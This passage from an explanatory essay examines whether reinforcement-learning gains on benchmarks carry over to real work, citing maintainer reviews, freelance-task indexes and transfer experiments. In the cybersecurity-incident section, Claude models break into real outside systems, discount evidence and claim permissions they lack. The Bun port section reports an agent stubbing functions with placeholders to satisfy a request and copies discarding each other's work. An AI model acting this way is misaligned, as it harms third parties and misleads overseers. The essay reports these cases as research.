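His explanation combines two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that benchmark scores overstate what a model can do in ordinary work. That could happen just because the grading program checks too little, even if the training carried over widely to other domains. The second is that RL in one domain fails to help in other domains, or makes the model worse there. That could be true even if the benchmark accurately scored the narrow skill the model learned.

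### Code that passes the tests and code that maintainers accept

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from open-source projects, and a model solves one when its patch passes the project's tests. Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, also care about things the tests don't check. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's issues. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to merge a change.) The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The patches came from five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and 265 of the patches had passed the automated tests.

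Maintainers' decisions are noisy, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these, and METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68% to adjust for the noise. Across the five models, the share of patches that passed the automated tests was 24.2 percentage points above the adjusted acceptance rate, with a standard error of 2.7, and 34.9 points above the unadjusted one. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

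The adjustment could be biased if maintainers recognised some of the human patches from the project's history and accepted them more readily. This would raise the baseline and make the models look worse than they are.

Maintainers rejected some patches over style and the project's conventions. They rejected others because the patch didn't solve the problem, or solved it but broke other code in ways the tests missed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches failed at their core function. Claude 4 Opus produced working but badly written patches in many cases where earlier models had failed, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved the quality of the code.

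This fits Sutskever's account, since RL that rewards only passing tests doesn't train a model to meet a maintainer's other standards. But a model without that training would probably fall short of them too, and METR had no such model for comparison. Each model also had only one attempt, without the feedback a human contributor would normally get, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

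If developers' focus on benchmarks caused the gap, we might expect it to widen as they trained harder on this kind of task. METR found that the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that led the benchmark on release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn alone it reversed. This evidence is too weak to support the claim that the gap is growing.

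Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that contributors write tests to check one specific change, so the tests can reject a different solution that also works. To check for this, METR showed maintainers 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and the maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. The grading errors on this benchmark therefore mostly favour the models.

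The models in METR's study are now more than a year old, but the newest ones still do better on benchmarks than at work. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee. But this is one employer's standard, which is demanding and somewhat arbitrary, and a model can be very useful without meeting it.

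### Freelance projects that people judge

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs published in October 2025, uses human judges from the start. An agent gets the brief and files from a real freelance commission, such as redesigning an engagement ring or animating an advertisement. The judges compare its work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects where they rate the agent's work at least as good.

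The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The index has 240 projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, so the number the best agent completed acceptably rose from 6 to about 99 in thirteen months.

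The models' fast improvement at ring design and animation suggests that their skill extends beyond competition mathematics and unit tests. But the index has been a public benchmark since October 2025, so developers could have built training tasks like its projects. Some of the rise also comes from changes in how the models were tested. For the newer ones, the Center for AI Safety used better harnesses, allowed up to 24 hours per project, and added a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it. The center found the critic especially useful because the working agents overrated their own output, which resembles the blind spot that Tsui measured.

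The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent, and got the same result METR had found on different work. It tuned the AI judge on four earlier models until its acceptance rate matched the human rate of 3.3%, but the judge then accepted far too much work from the next two models.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
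| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, alongside an untextured, malformed 3D model. This could fool a judge who didn't open the 3D file. The automated judge's main fault was exaggerating how much the newer models had improved. It still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human scores.

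Models with similar coding scores can also differ widely on more varied work. On FrontierCode 2.0, a test of coding agents, Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* lists scores of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. On the freelance index, Anthropic's figures are 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for each of the other two. It would be hard to predict the freelance results from the coding scores.

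### RL on one kind of task, tests on another

These comparisons can't show how far skill from any particular kind of training carries over, because frontier developers train their models on many kinds of tasks and publish few details. Measuring this requires experiments in which researchers choose the training tasks.

Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with RL on the recorded history of open-source software. The model wrote a patch from an issue and the relevant code, and the reward measured how similar the patch was to the developers' own. The model also improved on five kinds of task outside its training: writing functions, using code libraries, predicting what code does, mathematics and general language understanding. A copy that learned software repair by imitation got worse on these tasks on average.

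Three of the five tasks are still programming, so the evidence for transfer beyond programming comes only from mathematics and language understanding. Even so, the results are the opposite of what the benchmark explanation predicts, and the imitation control makes them stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison alone.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested a smaller change of task. The model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king each counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. The model trained with RL did well under the new rule, while the one trained by imitation did badly under it despite doing well under the old one. The same contrast appeared in a navigation task. Imitation training still helped by giving the model a stable answer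 format, which made the later RL work better.

The card game is relevant to Sutskever's suspicion that RL makes models unaware of what is in front of them. A model that ignored the prompt and relied on habit would keep counting the king as 10, and here imitation produced that habit. However, only one rule of the game changes, so a good result doesn't show that the skill would help with other tasks.

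### When gains on familiar problems stop spreading

Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *EEPO*, report the clearest sign that narrow training can lower accuracy on other problems. They ran RL on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with about 8,500 hard problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Entropy fell steeply within the first few steps, although the reward included a bonus for keeping it high. As training continued, accuracy rose on held-out MATH problems but declined on AMC 2023, a different high-school contest. The researchers conclude that the model was overfitting, or learning what works on the training problems instead of reasoning that works elsewhere.

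They blame the feedback loop that d'Aliberti and colleagues broke with stored solutions. Their remedy, also called EEPO, instead acts while the model is sampling its eight answers to a problem. The training software samples four answers, adjusts a temporary copy of the model so that it is less likely to write them, and samples the other four from that copy. This adjustment weights each token by −log(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. A token with probability 0.95 gets a weight of about 3.0 and one with probability 0.1 gets about 0.1, so the adjustment mostly suppresses tokens the model gave a high probability. All eight answers then go into an ordinary RL update of the original model.

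The table shows accuracy before RL, after ordinary RL and after EEPO. The averages cover four mathematics benchmarks, or five for Qwen3.

| Model | Average: before | Ordinary RL | EEPO | AMC 2023: before | Ordinary RL | EEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 9.9% | 21.0% | 26.1% | 20.0% | 30.3% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 14.1% | 17.6% | 23.4% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% |
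| Qwen3, 8 billion | 29.0% | 34.7% | 38.3% | 52.5% | 50.0% | 62.5% |

Ordinary RL more than doubled the small Qwen model's average, and the model's AMC score ended well above where it started. This suggests that the model fell from a peak it reached earlier in training but still did better on unfamiliar contests than it had without RL. Only the 8-billion-parameter model ended with a lower AMC score than it started with, by 2.5 points. Nearly all the AMC scores are multiples of 2.5, which implies a test of 40 questions, so that drop is one question and EEPO's advantages over ordinary RL are about five or six questions.

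Variety does seem to help transfer within mathematics, because every model did better when the researchers kept its answers more varied. On the small Qwen model, a larger entropy bonus alone achieved more than half of EEPO's improvement in the average score. But *EEPO* uses only mathematics benchmarks, so it offers no evidence about other subjects. The seven losses on multiple-choice knowledge tests after Liu and colleagues' mathematics RL are more relevant to those.

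### Models that stop declining to answer

RL can also remove a useful behavior that the reward doesn't measure, such as pointing out that a question has no answer. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, wrote math problems that can't be solved, for example because a necessary quantity is missing, and tested models on them before and after ordinary RL. The rate at which the models declined to answer fell by more than 80%.

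The update rule from the toy model explains why. With verifiable rewards, "I don't know" always scores 0, while a guess that is right one time in ten scores 0.1 on average. Suppose a model declines a solvable problem with probability 0.2 and solves it with probability 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, one update lowers the logit for declining by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Problems the model never solves produce no update, so it learns not to decline from problems it can solve, where declining is a mistake. The effect spreads to unanswerable problems through the shared parameters.

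When Song and colleagues made 10% of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded the model for declining them, it regained most of its earlier willingness to do so and lost little accuracy on solvable problems. The improvement also spread to factual questions outside mathematics. Whether the same training method spread a good habit or a bad one thus depended on which problems the developers included.

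This matters for debugging because users' bug reports often leave out information, and a model that always produces a patch will produce one even when it should ask what went wrong.

### An over-practised model

Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, created something like the over-practised student in Sutskever's analogy. Sheikh started with a 9-billion-parameter base model that already solved 94.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems. One copy, the drilled model, trained on 579 correct solutions about eight times each. Another copy trained for the same number of updates on 4,480 different solutions, once each. Sheikh then gave both copies further training unrelated to mathematics and retested them on the problems.

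The table gives accuracy after each kind of further training. "Instructions" is one ordinary pass through 8,544 everyday requests with human-written replies. "Harsh instructions" is 20 updates on some of the same data at three times the learning rate. "Bare answers" is 20 equally strong updates on puzzles whose example answers contain no reasoning.

| Model | No further training | Instructions | Harsh instructions | Bare answers |
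|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Saw each solution once | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Same few problems, new solution each time | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| Sharpened without repetition | 93.1% | not tested | 95.0% | 92.4% |

A test given right after the first training would not have distinguished the drilled model from the others. The damage recurred with other models and new sets of problems, though its size varied by run. Under the harsh instructions, the drilled model lost between 12.6 and 61.1 points more than its counterpart.

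Training repeatedly on the same texts caused the damage, not heavy practice on a few problems. The model in the third row trained on the drilled model's 579 problems equally often, but with a different correct solution each time, and was unharmed.

All of this repetition came from supervised training, which limits what we can learn about RL from the experiment. In RL, the model returns to the same problems but writes new attempts each time, which is closer to the third row than to the first. Sheikh also tested an RL-trained model in a separate experiment with an arithmetic puzzle. After training on bare answers, two models that had trained repeatedly on the RL-trained model's solutions lost about 70 points, while the RL-trained model itself lost at most 4.2.

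RL could still come to resemble drilling if it narrowed a model until its new attempts were almost copies of the old ones, as in d'Aliberti and colleagues' runs without replay. However, a related test by Sheikh gives reason not to infer fragility from narrowing alone. The drilled model had become more confident in choices the base model already favoured, so it gave each token of the base model's own solutions about 10% less probability on average. Sheikh produced three-quarters of this shift in another model, the sharpened model in the table, by training it once on solutions sampled at temperature 0.5, which are closer to the base model's most likely choices. The sharpened model kept its accuracy, so more confident probabilities were not enough to make a model fragile, although a threshold between the two levels remains possible.

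Forgetting under further training is also different from failing on unfamiliar work. Sutskever's first student faces new problems after the exam, whereas Sheikh's models went through more training. Developers need to worry about this forgetting, since recipes such as DeepSeek-R1's apply more supervised fine-tuning after RL, but running a finished model doesn't cause it.

The experiment closest to the over-practised student's situation taught a model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 within a limited length, which it couldn't already do. This time the drilled model did do worse on new problems, solving 37.9% of them, compared with 66.3% for the model that had seen each solution once. The model given new solutions to the same few problems came in between, which suggests that more problems and more varied solutions both help.

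On competition mathematics, the drilled model's skill was also easy to recover. After training on bare answers, it often gave up within a few lines or went in circles, and its median response was 103 tokens, compared with 1,294 for the model that had seen each solution once. Five updates on 160 new mathematics problems restored almost all of its accuracy. So did 20 updates on chat replies that contained reasoning but almost no mathematics. The drilled model had mostly stopped reasoning at length, so a test before those updates would have wrongly suggested that it could no longer do the mathematics.

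## What laboratories report about their most capable models

Most of the controlled experiments used models far smaller than those that companies now sell. Developers can watch their largest models during training and in daily use by their own staff, and they publish some of what they see. Their reports can show that a behaviour occurs in a very capable model, but they seldom show which training stage caused it, because the developer rarely has a version of the model trained without that stage.

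Observations of a finished product are even harder to interpret. The Claude Code bug that erased earlier reasoning was one of three changes that hurt the tool in spring 2026. Another was an instruction to write less. In combination with other prompt changes, it lowered coding quality until Anthropic removed it four days later. The three changes reached different users at different times, and Anthropic says their combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

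### Contradiction during training

The best-documented link between RL and self-contradiction in a very capable model comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February 2026 report on how it tested the model. During training, Anthropic saw cases of what it calls "answer thrashing", in which the model's reasoning alternates between two answers. In the published example, the model is calculating the area of a triangle. It correctly derives S = 24 from −½S = −12 but keeps writing 48. It says in its reasoning that it is typing 48 by accident, suggests that a demon has possessed it, derives 24 again, and gives 48 as its final answer.

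Anthropic often saw this on problems with a wrong answer key. The answer key for the triangle problem listed 48, so RL had given the model higher rewards for the wrong answer. Anthropic's researchers traced the 48 to a feature, a recognisable pattern in the model's activations, that promotes the output "48". This feature was already active during the problem statement, before any calculation. The model had apparently memorised the wrong answer.

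The update rule from the toy model shows how this could happen. Suppose the model answers 24 in 95% of its attempts and 48 in the other 5%. With the wrong key, its average score is 0.05. With a learning rate of 1, one update raises the logit for 48 by 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05, and lowers the logit for 24 by the same amount. The updates get larger as 48 becomes more common. Thousands of correctly labelled problems still reward sound algebra, which gives 24 on this problem. The model can earn reward on all of them by memorising 48 for this problem and calculating properly everywhere else.

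The swinging resembles the two-bug loop, and here RL seems responsible. But the cause appears to be a wrong answer key, which could do the same damage in a very broad set of tasks. The model also detects the contradiction and comments on it at length. Because the memorised answer belongs to one training problem, a user with a new bug is unlikely to trigger it. Anthropic did not see such episodes in ordinary pilot use and doesn't expect them to be common outside training.

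The Opus 4.6 system card gives no rate for thrashing. It reports that a feature linked to panic and anxiety was active in about 0.5% of RL attempts, but that feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning without thrashing. *Answer Thrashing*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model thrashed in about 0.01% of transcripts, about 70% less often than Opus 4.6. If the two rates are comparable, Opus 4.6 thrashed in roughly one transcript in 3,000. The later model usually recovered, but occasionally returned an empty answer. In one case it kept writing the wrong variable name in a program while trying to write another, so the problem isn't limited to numerical answers.

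Some of Anthropic's other observations of Opus 4.6 are closer to Sutskever's complaint. In one automated evaluation, the model kept revising solutions that already worked and introduced bugs late in the process, much like the models that Wang-Lin and colleagues asked to fix correct programs. Respondents to a survey of 16 Anthropic technical staff also reported that the model struggles to revise its work in light of new information and to keep track of large codebases. The same staff reported a median productivity gain of 100%, so they found the model very useful despite these weaknesses. Anthropic doesn't say what caused the weaknesses.

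### Pursuing a task despite the evidence

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic identified two recurring faults, which were biased reasoning, in which a model disregarded or misread evidence that its surroundings were real, and recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The models were fairly single-minded. They never pursued a goal beyond the exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal what they did.

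The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. The researchers tested whether the model could recognise the evidence by showing each piece to a separate copy without the rest of the session. These copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. For an internal research model of similar ability, the figures were 66% and 31%. Both models could therefore read the evidence correctly, but did so much less often during the task. Tsui's models similarly missed errors in their own replies that they caught in a user's message.

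Anthropic also tested whether a reminder would stop the model. It replayed the session from points near the harmful actions and inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When this message was the last thing in the context, Mythos 5 stopped immediately 90% of the time. The rate was 55% when one of the model's own turns followed the message, and 40% after three turns. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth.

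This is the closest any developer's published evidence comes to showing a very capable model losing track of what a user said. The reminder was still in the context, so missing history can't explain the result. A coding agent with the same weakness might follow an instruction not to touch a file, then edit that file a few steps later. RL could have strengthened the habit of continuing, but the result can be explained without it. Gumaan's small models also gave too much weight to their own recent actions.

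The models also contradicted themselves when questioned. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of causing real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It took back the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it lowered its estimate of the chance that its target was real from 5% to 2% or less without new evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 said in 75% of samples that it had permission to access its target. When the researchers asked who had given that permission, it conceded every time that it had none. Anthropic warns that the wording of a question affects the answer, so these replies are an imperfect guide to what a model had concluded while working.

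Anthropic investigated the biased reasoning and found no single cause. It ran 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke the behaviour and had another model score the severity from 1 to 10. Claude Opus 5 averaged about 4.4 early in its RL stage and 1.7 near the end. Milder forms, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules, did not become more common during RL in any of five models. In Mythos 5 they fell from 3.4% of training attempts to 2.0%. These results are evidence against the idea that more RL steadily makes a model more biased. However, the earliest versions tested had already been through some RL, so the results can't show whether the behaviour was present before RL began.

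Anthropic also made a comparison that developers rarely report. It took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through RL, which scored about 5.2 on the scenarios, and continued training it in two ways. The released version scored about 4.1. A copy trained on more "alignment environments", which are RL tasks that teach a model to respect limits, scored about 2.8. Some of these tasks are impossible and reward the model only for accepting that. Both versions went through RL with different rewards, as in Song and colleagues' experiment with unanswerable mathematics problems.

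Anthropic had early versions of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5 but feared they made the model lazy. Its employees also found a version trained without them much more usable. Anthropic released that version, whose training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, and now considers removing the tasks a mistake. The changes that made the model more convenient may therefore also have made it less likely to stop and ask, although the company didn't test the penalty separately.

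Flaws in other training tasks may have contributed. In about 0.025% of its RL attempts, Mythos 5 justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by saying that its surroundings were simulated. Most of these cases came from a group of computer-use tasks, some of which had no available solution. The surroundings in those tasks really were simulated, and Anthropic suggests that models trained mainly in simulations may lean towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure. If this hypothesis is right, the models carried an assumption from their training tasks into a setting where it was false, which is close to Sutskever's worry about narrow training.

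The results of RL vary between models. In a simulated version of the security exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Sonnet 5 in 12%. Anthropic cautions against taking the absolute rates literally, because the simulation software was set up to provoke bad behaviour.

### Consistent and scattered errors

If RL makes a model single-minded, its mistakes should be much the same from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far this is true of several reasoning models. They split a model's error into two parts:

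error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that remains after averaging many attempts at the same problem. Variance measures how much the attempts differ. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. A value of 0 means the model always fails in the same way, and higher values mean its failures are more scattered.

For code, each attempt becomes a list with a 1 for each test it passes and a 0 for each test it fails, and the error is the average squared difference between that list and a list of all 1s. Suppose a program has two tests, one for each bug in Sutskever's example, and every attempt fixes one bug but contains the other. The error is then always 0.5, but its make-up depends on how many attempts contain each bug.

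| Bug in the model's attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| The first in 90%, the second in 10% | 0.41 | 0.09 | 18% |
| Each in 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |

In the last row, the average list is (0.5, 0.5). Each entry in it is 0.5 away from 1, so bias² is 0.25. Each attempt's entries are also 0.5 away from that average, so the variance is 0.25. Narrowing would move a model up the table, towards more consistent errors.

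Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on scientific and general knowledge, software repair and questions about AI safety, taking at least 30 samples per question in most tests. The models' errors became more scattered as they reasoned longer or took more actions.

Harder problems take longer, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues split attempts at the same problem into those longer and shorter than the median. The longer attempts had clearly more scattered errors, even though the two groups were about equally accurate. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget had a much smaller effect, making errors slightly less scattered for every model except Sonnet 4. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy.

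These results fit poorly with the idea that heavily trained reasoning models simply become fixed on one answer. They don't rule out an effect of RL, because the researchers didn't test the same models before RL, when their errors might have been even more scattered.

A model can also be unpredictable between sessions but persistent within one. Suppose it picks one of two wrong explanations for a bug at random, then defends it for the rest of the conversation. Its errors would vary across fresh attempts, but each user would see it stick to one explanation. The momentum effect in Anthropic's incidents is consistent with this pattern. So is the internal research model's decision to stop when it recognised a real company, which it repeated in only 5.5% of replays from the same point. Hägele and colleagues measured only the variation between attempts, so their results are more relevant to narrowing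 than to how a model handles a long conversation.

### A large port with few regressions

Anyone who claims that models are brittle in general has to explain how they have completed some very large projects. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript toolkit Bun, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate its 535,496 lines of code from Zig into Rust. After 11 days, the new version passed the whole existing test suite on all six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the project cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

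Claude had a great deal of help with this work, without which a model that habitually brought back old bugs could hardly have finished it. Bun's tests, which contain more than a million checks, are written in TypeScript, so they worked unchanged on the new code. Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and he tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. One copy of Claude wrote each piece of code, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, which kept them from inheriting its assumptions. Sumner watched the process for most of the 11 days and changed the instructions when something went wrong.

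Some of the early problems look like the failures Sutskever described. Copies of Claude sharing the same files ran version-control commands that set aside or discarded each other's work, until Sumner prohibited those commands. When he asked Claude to make every part of the program compile, it replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which met the literal request but defeated its purpose. Claude also wrote long comments to justify workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any code that needed such a comment. Both habits stopped within hours.

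The tests missed 19 known regressions that the port introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checks a result also adds a file to a list. Zig always runs that line, but Rust leaves it out of the released program, so the file was never added. Mistakes like this come more from differences between the languages than from a model forgetting what it did earlier.

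Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, but the Rust version has been used outside his own tests. Sumner says Claude Code has run on it since June 2026, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own copy of Claude Code.

Porting is also an unusually favourable task, because the original program defined the correct behaviour and stayed available throughout. A copy of Claude that lost track of an earlier decision could look it up. In a chat like Sutskever's, the requirements change with each complaint, and there may be no tests to show that the first bug has returned. Sumner does not report how many times Claude undid its own changes. The port shows that a very capable model can make many local mistakes and still finish a huge job when tests and reviewers catch them, but it is weak evidence of how the same model would behave without those checks.
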